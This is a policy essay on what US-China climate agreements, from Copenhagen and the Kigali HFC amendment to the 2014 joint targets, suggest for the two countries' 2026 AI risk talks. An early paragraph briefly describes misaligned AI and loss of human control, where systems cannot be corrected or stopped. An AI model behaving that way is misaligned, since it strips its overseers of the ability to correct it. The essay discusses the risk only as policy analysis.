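# What US-China Climate Agreements Teach About Negotiating AI Risk Agreements

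## Why climate talks are used as a comparison for AI talks

The United States and China are the two largest emitters of greenhouse gases, and their companies and laboratories lead the world in artificial intelligence. Between 2013 and 2024, the two governments made a series of climate agreements while they were in dispute over trade, technology and Taiwan. In September 2026, they established a dialogue on advanced AI and agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The climate agreements are a useful comparison for the AI talks because their record, including the failures, shows what these two governments will promise each other about a shared danger when they have little mutual trust.

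### Frontier AI and the agreements governments might make

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older AI programs did one job, such as reading X-rays. Newer models will overtake this year's frontier models by next year, so an agreement that named particular models would soon be out of date. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, and American documents from 2026 use it where Chinese documents use "AI".

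*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, sorts the dangers of AI by their cause. Misuse covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. The worry is that one determined person with AI help could do what used to take a team of experts. Misalignment covers systems that pursue something their makers never intended. Its extreme form is loss of human control, when people can no longer correct or stop the system. Systemic harms, such as mass unemployment, are those for which no single actor is responsible. The chapter also describes conditions that make every other risk worse. One is racing, in which developers who fear falling behind release systems before testing them properly.

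Officials in Washington and Beijing have kept to a shorter list of risks, mostly weapons and cyberattacks, loss of control, and military accidents. A military accident could happen without an AI system going rogue. A system might misread a radar track, or recommend a strike faster than an officer can check it, and the other side could not tell the error from a deliberate order. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Their agreement was limited, however. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, while Trump warned that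 regulation could hamper innovation.

An AI risk agreement here means any understanding between governments meant to reduce serious harm from frontier AI, from a shared statement to a binding treaty. A shared statement is easy to issue and binds nobody. The Shenzhen understanding is one of these, at least as Bessent described it. An incident channel, which lets one government warn the other, gives officials something practical to do, though much depends on who decides that an incident is serious. Governments can also exchange technical knowledge. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expects the dialogue to include methods for testing advanced models before release.

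Stronger agreements would set rules for AI developers. In the Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments now discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each country could write such rules into its own law and announce them alongside the other's, without a binding agreement between them. A treaty would go further by imposing binding duties, and it would usually include verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the other is doing what it promised. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense also needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, an obstacle that shaped the climate talks from early on.

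### The climate convention and its two groups of countries

Climate diplomacy began with a treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments adopted in 1992 to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate. It came into force in March 1994 and had 194 parties by late 2009, according to the *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) from IISD, a research institute that follows UN environmental negotiations day by day.

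The convention's Annex I lists the industrialised countries and the former communist states of Europe, which were then moving to market economies. Countries not on the list, including China, have lighter duties. The reasoning was that rich countries had emitted most of the extra greenhouse gas and could better afford to act, while poor countries still had to grow. Negotiators use the term "differentiation" for giving countries different duties based on their wealth, past emissions or circumstances.

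The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the one climate treaty with binding national targets, constrained neither the United States nor China. The Annex I countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to an average of 5.2% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012, while the other countries, including China, took on no targets. Months before Kyoto, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such agreement that exempted developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

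By then the list was out of date. China's annual carbon dioxide emissions overtook those of the United States in about 2006, yet its formal duties were still those of a poor country in 1992. American negotiators argued that a treaty that bound their industry but not China's would do little for the climate and would help a competitor considerably. Chinese negotiators replied that developed countries had caused most of the warming so far, that the average Chinese citizen emitted far less than the average American, and that the United States had ratified a convention based on those facts. Both arguments had merit, which is partly why the deadlock lasted. In practice, the list changed only when a country volunteered. Malta did so in 2009 because it had joined the European Union and taken on matching obligations there, but China had no such reason to volunteer.

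### Copenhagen, December 2009

Governments had set the Copenhagen summit of December 2009 as the deadline for agreeing on what would follow Kyoto's first round of targets. They negotiated on two tracks. One dealt with new Kyoto targets for the Annex I countries and did not include the United States. The other, under the convention, included both the United States and the developing countries, and by June 2009 its draft text was nearly 200 pages long. Close to 115 world leaders attended the summit's final days.

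The two governments were far apart on emissions targets. China wanted Kyoto to continue and had called for developed countries to cut their emissions by at least 40% from the 1990 level by 2020. The United States offered a cut of about 17% from the 2005 level, or roughly 4% from the 1990 level, and wanted China and other large developing economies to make commitments of their own in the same agreement. China offered to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45% from the 2005 level by 2020, but presented this as a voluntary domestic measure. Because China's economy was growing so fast, its total emissions could still rise under that target.

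The dispute extended to the form of the agreement. The United States was one of five countries that had proposed new protocols under the convention. China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed both a new protocol and a formal negotiating group on the proposals. IISD recorded that China urged governments to carry out their existing commitments. A new protocol could have weakened the distinction between the two groups of countries, which China had strong reasons to preserve.

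Outside checking was even harder. On 17 December Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said the United States would help raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for poorer countries if all the major economies opened their actions to scrutiny. China would accept international checks on foreign-funded projects, but it regarded checks on measures it financed itself as an intrusion on its sovereignty.

Procedural disputes took up much of the remaining time. The Danish hosts planned to introduce their own compromise texts, many delegations objected, and on 16 December a plenary meeting scheduled for 1 p.m. opened at 10 p.m. The UN Development Programme (2010) noted that neither formal track produced a finished text. Meanwhile, a group of heads of state negotiated a separate document, the Copenhagen Accord. Barack Obama settled its last points with Premier Wen Jiabao and the leaders of India, Brazil and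 South Africa on the evening of 18 December.

The Danish prime minister presented the Accord to the full conference at three in the morning and gave delegates an hour to consider it. Most negotiating groups wanted to adopt it, including those that spoke for the poorest countries and the small islands. But the parties to the convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, and a few determined objectors can stop a decision. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan were among those who objected, some to the content and nearly all to the way a small group had made the deal. After nearly thirteen hours, the conference "took note" of the Accord instead of adopting it.

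The remaining text had twelve paragraphs. It contained the goal of keeping warming below 2°C, a promise of money, and two appendices where developed countries would enter targets and developing countries would enter actions, each choosing its own. Developing countries would report every two years on measures they had verified themselves, then take part in "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines that respected national sovereignty. The law journal article *Implications of the Copenhagen Accord for Global Climate Governance* observed that the text no longer included any timetable for a binding agreement.

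*Four lessons from 30 years of US-China climate cooperation*, by Wang and Bland, gives a kinder account of the summit. It credits the two countries with saving the summit from collapse by announcing coordinated pledges on the same day. That seems generous. If these were the pledges of late November 2009, Washington published its figure on the 25th and Beijing on the 26th, and the summit came close to collapse anyway, over legal form and checking, which the pledges did nothing to settle. Still, some of what the leaders improvised that night returned in the Paris Agreement of 2015, including targets that countries choose for themselves and review without inspectors. The biggest change was that Washington and Beijing settled their main differences in private a year before the Paris conference met.

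### The case for the comparison, and the arms control alternative

The most obvious reason to compare the two sets of talks is that both are between the United States and China. Georgetown University's *U.S.-China Dialogue on Climate Change Background Report* (2017) describes the two countries as holding "widely diverging perspectives" on climate until shortly before 2014. Their announcement in November of that year surprised most observers. A gap like the one at the 2009 Copenhagen summit can therefore narrow within five years. Both sets of talks have also produced working groups, which are standing bodies of officials with set topics and regular meetings. A working group was among the first things the two governments created for climate, in 2013. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in the September 2026 summit in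 Washington, but they valued the working groups that came out of it.

Climate change and AI both pose dangers that the United States and China share, at least in part. Carbon dioxide warms the planet wherever it is emitted, and the harm from an engineered pathogen or an AI system beyond anyone's control would not stay within one country either. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described AI as a risk common to both countries but expected competition to hinder cooperation.

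That competition is intense. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. AsiaOne reported that Bessent, after praising the understanding on military AI, said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Climate negotiators also worked amid rivalry, but the comparison is limited because a country gives up less military power by cutting its emissions than by holding back its AI.

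Arms control is the usual alternative comparison. When the September agreement became public, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) called the incident channel "nuclear-hotline-style", after the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, following the Cuban missile crisis. The parallel suits military accidents well, and arms control has a far richer tradition of verification than climate, with inspectors counting missiles on the other side's bases. But that tradition is almost entirely American and Soviet, later Russian. The United States and China have never concluded a treaty limiting their nuclear weapons. Missiles also belong to governments, whereas private companies develop much of frontier AI and sell it to the public, so any AI rules must cover a commercial industry, as climate rules do. The hotline is therefore the closer model for an incident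 channel, while climate is closer for promises about what each government will require of its own firms.

### Timeline

AI reached the leaders' agenda through several channels. Fudan University (2026) credited the Beijing summit of May 2026 with giving the subject a more pragmatic framework. In September, days before Xi arrived in Washington, the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On climate, Wang and Bland date the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to 2021, but it took effect in November 2020, and the US rejoined in 2021.

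| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1992 | Governments adopt the UN climate convention |
| December 1997 | Governments adopt the Kyoto Protocol |
| December 2009 | The Copenhagen summit ends without a binding agreement |
| April 2013 | The US and China create a Climate Change Working Group |
| June 2013 | Obama and Xi agree to work together on HFCs, a family of greenhouse gases used in cooling |
| November 2014 | Obama and Xi announce national climate targets side by side in Beijing |
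| December 2015 | Governments adopt the Paris Agreement |
| September 2016 | The US and China formally join the Paris Agreement |
| November 2020 | The first US withdrawal from Paris takes effect; the US rejoins in February 2021 |
| November 2021 | The two governments issue a joint climate declaration in Glasgow |
| August 2022 | China suspends climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan |
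| November 2023 | The two governments issue the Sunnylands Statement on climate; Joe Biden and Xi agree to hold government talks on AI |
| May 2024 | US and Chinese officials hold AI talks in Geneva |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| January 2025 | Trump orders a second withdrawal from Paris, which takes effect in January 2026 |
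| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, with AI among the subjects |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi establish the SI Dialogue, which China calls the AI Dialogue, and agree to create an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; Bessent reports an understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions |

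## The 2013 agreement on HFC gases

The first climate agreement between Obama and Xi covered hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) rather than carbon dioxide. HFCs are synthetic gases used to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, and in foams, aerosols and fire extinguishers. They became common because they do almost no harm to the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, whereas the CFCs and HCFCs they replaced destroy it. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, warms the planet about as much as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, warms it about as much as 14,800 tonnes.

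### A small problem with a treaty at hand

HFCs make up only about 2% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to *Kigali*, a web page from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaties. But without controls, HFC emissions were growing by more than 10% a year. The White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013) warned that they could equal nearly a fifth of carbon dioxide emissions by 2050.

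HFCs were also easy to separate from the rest of the climate problem. They come from a limited number of chemical plants, whereas carbon dioxide comes from nearly every power station, car and steelworks. The United States and China were the two largest producers and consumers of HFCs, according to *US and China Agree to Phase Out Super Greenhouse Gases* (2013), a statement from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Substitutes already existed for many uses, though not all, including ammonia, propane and a newer class of synthetic refrigerants called HFOs.

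Most importantly, an existing treaty could cover HFCs. Governments had adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every country had joined. The protocol limits production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A government can calculate both figures from factory and customs records, without measuring leaks from millions of air conditioners. Developing countries start their cuts later, and since 1990 a Multilateral Fund, financed by richer countries, has paid the extra costs of their compliance. Members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. China already had experience with the system, since the fund had approved a plan to close down China's HCFC production.

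### From Sunnylands to Kigali

Opponents of using the Montreal Protocol for HFCs argued that the gases legally belonged under the climate convention because they do not deplete ozone. Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed adding HFCs to the protocol in 2009. The United States, Canada and Mexico put forward a similar proposal, but for years the members could not even agree to set up a group to discuss it.

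Obama and Xi met at the Sunnylands estate in California on 7 and 8 June 2013. National Security Adviser Thomas Donilon told reporters that officials had done most of the work on HFCs beforehand (Reuters, carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists, 2013). The two presidents agreed to phase down HFCs by "using the expertise and institutions of the Montreal Protocol", among other means. Countries would still account for HFC emissions under the climate convention. China could therefore accept controls under the ozone treaty without conceding that HFCs had left the convention, which placed lighter duties on developing countries. *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons* (Hart, 2013) treated the pledge as a change in Beijing's position.

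The Sunnylands text was a single sentence with no dates or quantities, and it did not mention an amendment. The two presidents did so when they met again three months later, on 6 September. In The White House's *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs* (2013), they called for a formal group to discuss an amendment, along with money, technology, costs and the safety of substitutes. Achim Steiner, then head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), called the joint signal a "confidence builder" in a UNEP statement.

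Other countries moved more slowly. The protocol's members failed to agree on the amendment proposals in October 2013, and a year later they agreed only to schedule a workshop. They did not commit to working towards an amendment in 2016 until they met in Dubai in November 2015. The two largest producers had settled on a treaty at one summit, but bringing in everyone else, including India and the Gulf states, took another 29 months.

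The protocol's technical panel compared the costs and benefits of the four proposals under negotiation in 2016. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016) gives the results for developing countries up to 2050. The North American schedule would avoid about 76 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and cost the fund $3.4 to $5.3 billion. India's later schedule would avoid 26 billion tonnes and cost $9.3 to $14.2 billion. Delay would be worse for the climate and more expensive for the donors, because developing countries would build more HFC equipment and factories in the meantime.

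The final negotiations were in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. A Chinese and an Australian official chaired the main group. By Thursday night the group had adjourned without reaching some of the hardest issues, and many delegates expected to fail. Negotiators put the package together in private meetings on Friday. More than 40 ministers had come, so negotiators could no longer stall by saying they had to consult their capitals. At 6:54 on Saturday morning, 15 October, the members adopted the Kigali Amendment.

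### Four timetables

The amendment divides countries into four groups, and UNEP's fact sheet *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* lists their schedules. Each country measures its cuts against a baseline, which is its average HFC level over three years plus a share of its older HCFC baseline. The added share allows for users who were still switching from HCFCs to HFCs. Under a freeze, a country's HFC level may not exceed its baseline.

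| Countries | Baseline | Freeze | Cuts from baseline | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries, including the US | HFCs in 2011–2013, plus 15% of HCFC baseline | None | 10% in 2019, 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | HFCs in 2011–2013, plus 25% of HCFC baseline | None | 5% in 2020, 35% in 2025, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
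| Most developing countries, including China | HFCs in 2020–2022, plus 65% of HCFC baseline | 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% in 2045 |
| Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, UAE | HFCs in 2024–2026, plus 65% of HCFC baseline | 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% in 2047 |

Every member that ratifies Kigali has a target, whereas under Kyoto that depended on which list a country was on. Kigali's lists determine when a country's target starts and who pays. China makes its first reduction ten years after the United States and reaches its final step, which is slightly smaller, nine years after the United States does. These terms are generous to the world's largest HFC producer, but they are binding. The delay also had a practical justification. IGSD (2016), an environmental law institute, expected early cuts in rich countries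 to create a mass market for the alternatives and lower their prices before poorer countries had to buy them. India and the Gulf states got still more time, partly because some alternatives work less well in extreme heat.

The negotiations were difficult. Developing countries were discussing six separate groups in July and reduced them to two in Kigali. Indonesia and Thailand wanted a freeze in 2025 but gave way. On the last night, Russia argued that HFCs were outside the protocol's mandate and that payments for them should be voluntary. The European Union rejected this because many countries had made extra funding a condition of agreeing.

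However, China's baseline years were still in the future when the negotiators chose them, so its producers could earn a larger allowance by making more HFCs during those years. The fund limited the reward by refusing to pay for converting factory capacity installed after 1 January 2020. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), production and consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023. In a July draft, the Secretariat praised the fall as well ahead of these countries' obligations. But the fall also began in the first year after the main group's baseline period ended, as one would expect if some producers had been building up their allowances.

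### Why the Senate said yes

China ratified the amendment in 2021. On 21 September 2022 the US Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27, five more than the required two-thirds, with 21 Republicans in favour. The Senate had unanimously opposed a Kyoto-style agreement 25 years earlier.

By then, Congress had written the cuts into American law. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, passed in December 2020 and signed by Trump, required an 85% reduction in HFC production and consumption by 2036. The Congressional Research Service's *Hydrofluorocarbon Phasedown* (2026) shows that the law's steps match the amendment's. Ratification therefore required no new legislation and gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) no new powers. Shelley Moore Capito, the senior Republican on the Senate's environment committee, gave this as her reason for voting yes, according to the Congressional Record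 (2022).

Business also wanted the treaty. Its supporters included the US Chamber of Commerce, the American Chemistry Council and Honeywell, another senator said in the Congressional Record. American companies had developed many of the substitutes and wanted to export them. They could also lose HFC trade if the United States stayed out, because parties to the amendment are to stop trading HFCs with non-parties from 2033.

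The treaty began as cooperation with China, but it won Senate votes partly because several senators presented it as a way to beat China. Robert Menendez, the Democrat who chaired the foreign relations committee, argued that Chinese firms had "doubled down on yesterday's chemicals" and would lose customers to American firms. The Senate also voted 96 to 0 to declare that China is not a developing country, and it required the Secretary of State to propose removing China from the protocol's list of developing countries. Menendez supported the declaration but pointed out that China's status would be the same whether or not the United States joined the treaty.

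The domestic law has helped the policy survive a change of government. In March 2026, more than a year into Trump's second term, the Congressional Research Service reported that the United States was still phasing down HFCs under both the 2020 law and the amendment, and was carrying out the 40% step. The EPA had proposed in October 2025 to relax deadlines for home air conditioners, food shops, cold stores and chip factories, but those rules govern particular kinds of equipment. The national limits are in the statute, which only Congress can change.

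By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reports that global HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their initial targets.

### The CFC-11 emissions

The Montreal Protocol relies mainly on governments' reports about themselves. In the 2010s, scientists found from measurements of the air that some of the reported figures for CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, could not be right. The protocol had required all countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010, so its concentration in the air should have kept falling steadily as old foam released the last of it. Instead the decline slowed, and in 2018 American government scientists concluded that emissions had been rising for several years. Measurements from remote stations showed that global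 emissions had risen, but could only place the source somewhere in eastern Asia.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced the increase to eastern China using two stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Both stations sample the air frequently. When the wind has crossed an industrial area, the concentration of the gas jumps above its background level, and at Gosan these jumps had grown larger. The researchers then simulated how the gas travels, using weather data and computer models, and worked out which pattern of emissions best explained the readings.

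The researchers found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the worldwide rise. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, as the researchers explained in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. They thought new production was the likely cause.

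The measurements could not show which industry was responsible, but the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* cites earlier reports by the Environmental Investigation Agency and the New York Times that Chinese foam makers were still using CFC-11. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021), by Rigby and other scientists, used measurements from the same stations and found that eastern China's emissions had dropped to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below their level before the rise. Because the undercover reporting, the measurements and the Chinese inspections came so close together, nobody can say how much each contributed to the decline.

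This is the strongest case of outside detection in the climate record. China had resisted outside checks at Copenhagen, but sampling the air in South Korea didn't require its permission. The method had advantages that are hard to repeat. CFC-11 has no natural source, and since new production was illegal everywhere, any sustained rise was suspicious. HFCs remain legal in shrinking amounts, so a plume of HFC-134a doesn't by itself prove a violation. The stations also happened to lie downwind of the provinces responsible. The researchers warned in The Conversation (2019) of gaps in the world's monitoring networks. Even with these advantages, locating the source took about six years from the start of the rise.

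### What made a binding deal possible

Negotiating HFCs separately from the rest of climate policy meant that neither government had to settle anything about coal, cars or historical blame. But a narrow subject was not enough, since Micronesia's equally narrow 2009 proposal made no progress for years. By 2016 the two largest producers had agreed on which treaty to use, and the technical panel had estimated what each option would cost. Donors had promised funding, and countries that needed more time could delay the cuts but still had to make them. In the United States, Congress passed the law before the Senate voted on the treaty, and the companies best placed to block it expected to make money from it.

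The closest parallel for AI so far is the November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. It too addresses one narrow danger within a much larger dispute and requires little of either government. But no treaty or fund supports it, and it is much less clear than it was for CFC-11 that anyone could detect a violation. To find an AI counterpart to HFCs, negotiators would need a practice that both governments can define and count, and an alternative that their companies are willing to sell.

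Carbon dioxide did not meet those conditions either. It came from the whole energy system, and no existing treaty had comparable trade rules or the same record of Senate approval. When Obama and Xi addressed carbon dioxide in November 2014, they announced national targets but no binding cuts.

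## The 2014 joint announcement of national targets

Obama and Xi announced their countries' climate targets together in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The United States intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and it intended to raise the non-fossil share of its energy to around 20% by 2030. American and Chinese officials had negotiated the announcement for nine months, almost entirely in secret.

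### The Climate Change Working Group

The main negotiators already knew each other well. Todd Stern, the American climate envoy, first met Xie Zhenhua in March 2009. Xie was a vice chairman of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the agency that drafts China's five-year plans. In NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)*, Stern guessed that they had met more than a hundred times, and each took the other to his home town. From April 2013 they chaired the US-China Climate Change Working Group, which the two governments created during John Kerry's first visit to China as Secretary of State.

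The founding statement, which Xinhua's *Joint China-US Statement on Climate Change* (2013) reproduced in full, gave the group the modest task of reviewing existing cooperation and suggesting new projects in time for the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. Senior officials from both countries met for the Dialogue every summer, so officials always had a deadline for results.

In July 2013 the group launched projects on heavy vehicles, smart electricity grids, carbon capture, energy efficiency and emissions data. Most of the work was technical and fairly small in scale, judging by the report the U.S.-China Climate Change Working Group (2014) submitted a year later. Regulators compared how they set fuel standards for lorries, and planned to test the same engine in laboratories in Xiamen and the United States and compare the results. Chinese energy companies paired with American firms and universities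 on four carbon capture projects. American officials helped the NDRC develop emissions reporting for industries such as power, steel and cement.

None of these projects committed either country to a national target, but they gave officials from several ministries practice in working together. The reporting project also addressed a gap, since nobody can confirm a peak in emissions without good data. In the *U.S.-China Joint Statement on Climate Change* (2014), issued on 15 February, the two governments agreed to also use the group to share their plans for limiting emissions after 2020. It was therefore public knowledge that they were comparing plans, though they kept the idea of announcing their targets together private.

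### Nine months of bargaining

That idea dated from January 2014, when Kerry asked Stern what they should try next with China, as Stern recalled in an interview for Georgetown University's *Todd Stern* (2019). Governments were due to conclude a new climate agreement in Paris at the end of 2015. A member of Stern's staff suggested that Obama and Xi announce their national targets for Paris together, a year early, when both would be in Beijing for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China would agree, because it had always negotiated alongside other developing countries.

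*How a deal was sealed*, by the journalist Goodell, gives the fullest account of what followed. In February Stern phoned Xie from Seoul and argued that an ambitious joint announcement would build momentum for Paris. Xie was interested. Kerry raised the idea with Xi in Beijing a few days later, but the Chinese leaders "were not eager to pursue it", according to John Podesta, the White House counsellor who led on climate for Obama. Podesta had been Stern's boss in the Clinton White House, which must have made it easier for the State Department and the White House to work together.

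Obama now had to intervene himself. In March he proposed a climate agreement in a letter to Xi that also covered other subjects, including North Korea and the South China Sea. Goodell describes no attempt to trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. In June the EPA proposed the Clean Power Plan, a set of rules to cut carbon emissions from power plants by 30% by 2030. Congress was not going to pass a climate law, so regulation was the best evidence Obama could offer that the United States would act.

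The Strategic and Economic Dialogue met in Beijing in July. Podesta, Stern and Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz spent a full day beforehand with their Chinese counterparts, discussing what different levels of carbon cuts would cost. Xie and Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli, who was responsible for climate policy, told the Americans that a deal might be possible, but not until 2015. When the meeting ended, Stern still did not know whether China would offer a limit on carbon, a limit on coal or a quota for renewable energy.

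Obama sent a second letter in early September, focused on the November visit. Later that month Zhang went to a UN climate summit in New York in Xi's place. He asked to see Obama and told him that Xi had decided to make the deal and wanted to announce it in Beijing around the time of APEC. Some observers took Xi's absence from the summit as a sign that China was not serious. Goodell relies mostly on American officials for these events, so it remains unclear why the Chinese leaders changed their minds between July and September.

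China did not offer numbers until the last week of October, when Podesta and Stern returned to Beijing. The Americans wanted China's emissions to peak before 2030. Chinese officials replied that the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, had already approved that date. The Americans expected critics at home to say that Obama had given China permission to pollute for 16 years. But they knew China had an internal goal of 20% non-fossil energy by 2030, and they pressed China to include it in the announcement. The Chinese hesitated to make the goal public. They also wanted wording on the different duties of developed and developing countries that the Americans could not accept, and Podesta and Stern went home without a deal.

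The two sides kept negotiating by email and phone. Even the targets were still unsettled the day before Obama left for Beijing, according to Politico's *The climate deal that almost wasn't* (2014), and the Americans learned only shortly before take-off that the two governments would announce the deal jointly. Officials settled the last points the day before the summit began. China agreed to publish the 20% goal, to try to peak its emissions early, and to describe its target as part of a longer move away from carbon. The United States accepted a reference to differentiation.

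Susan Biniaz, the State Department's lead climate lawyer, wrote the compromise on differentiation. The 1992 convention refers to countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", which China had long read as permanently dividing countries into two groups. Biniaz added "in light of different national circumstances". China kept the traditional phrase, and the United States could argue that a country's duties should change as its circumstances change.

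### Why secrecy, the summit and Beijing mattered

Goodell travelled with the American delegation in July and heard no hint of a secret deal, on or off the record. Stern said in the Georgetown interview that nothing leaked in nine months, though many people knew. He had been at Copenhagen when someone leaked the Danish hosts' draft early in the conference, infuriating governments that had never seen it. The Danes had been drafting an agreement for everyone. In 2014 the Americans and Chinese were discussing their own targets, which no other government had a right to approve, so secrecy caused much less resentment.

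Secrecy also made it easier to abandon the talks. Podesta said the Americans could still have walked away in the final days, and neither president would have had to explain a public collapse. Xi probably avoided months of complaints from other developing countries, and Obama avoided a fight over the deal during that autumn's congressional elections. But secrecy also meant that Obama had built no support for the deal in Congress. David Victor, a political scientist, told Goodell that it was not yet clear whether this was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement".

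Without the APEC summit, the two sides might well have kept to China's timetable of 2015. The summit date put pressure on both of them because China, as host, wanted something big to announce, and climate was to be the highlight of Obama's first visit to the country in five years. If only one side had needed a success in November, the other could have waited for better terms.

Announcing the target in Beijing suited Xi. Doing so at the UN in New York in September might have looked like a response to foreign pressure, whereas in the Great Hall of the People he was the host and Obama's equal. Still, the joint appearance was a departure for China. *A detailed look at the US and China's historic climate deal* (Hope, 2014) quotes Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, who observed that Beijing would normally have presented such goals as its own decision, even if it had developed them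 together with Washington. China had done roughly that before Copenhagen.

### How parallel national pledges work

The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) is mostly a list of intentions. The United States "intends to achieve" its 26–28% cut and will make "best efforts" to reach 28%. China intends its emissions to peak around 2030, with best efforts to peak early, and intends to raise the non-fossil share of its energy to around 20%. Each country set its pledge under its own law, and the two announced their pledges together without a contract between them.

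Neither pledge was legally conditional on the other. If China missed its target for peaking emissions, the United States would have no legal claim against it, and the American target would stand. The announcement provides for no inspections or penalties. The Office of the Federal Register filed it among presidential documents as a joint statement (*Joint Statement-U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change*, 2014), and Obama never sent it to the Senate, where Republicans had won a majority eight days before the announcement.

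Politically, the pledges depended on each other until the day of the announcement. Stern explained that each government had to be "adequately comfortable" with the other's target, because neither president wanted to stand beside the other to announce a weak target. Either could refuse to appear if the other offered too little. They lost that leverage once they made the announcement, and the security of each pledge then depended on the domestic policy behind it.

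For the United States, that policy was mainly regulation. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2014) described the 2025 target as achievable under existing law, through measures such as the Clean Power Plan and standards for vehicles and appliances. The country would have to cut emissions by 2.3–2.8% a year between 2020 and 2025, about twice the 1.2% annual average for 2005–2020. A later president could reverse such regulations, and Trump later did so.

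Dwortzan writes in *Paving the Way for Policy* that China's targets came out of about three years of planning, during which officials weighed economic growth against air pollution and foreign pressure. Podesta expected China to write the targets into law. The White House estimated that to reach a 20% non-fossil share, China would have to add 800–1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity by 2030, close to the entire generating capacity of the United States.

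The negotiations clearly changed how the targets were presented, but their effect on the targets themselves is less clear. China did not move its peak year, and the American figure came from the administration's own study of what was technically and politically feasible. The July talks about costs may have influenced both numbers, but no available account shows by how much. The Americans got China to make the announcement before 2015, publish the 20% goal and promise to try to peak early. China secured the wording on differentiation. Each government also got to announce its target alongside the other.

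### What the two presidents gained

Opponents of climate policy in the United States had long argued that American cuts were pointless while China did nothing. The joint announcement gave Obama a response to that argument a week after his party had lost the Senate. It also gave him influence over the Paris negotiations while most countries were still working out their positions.

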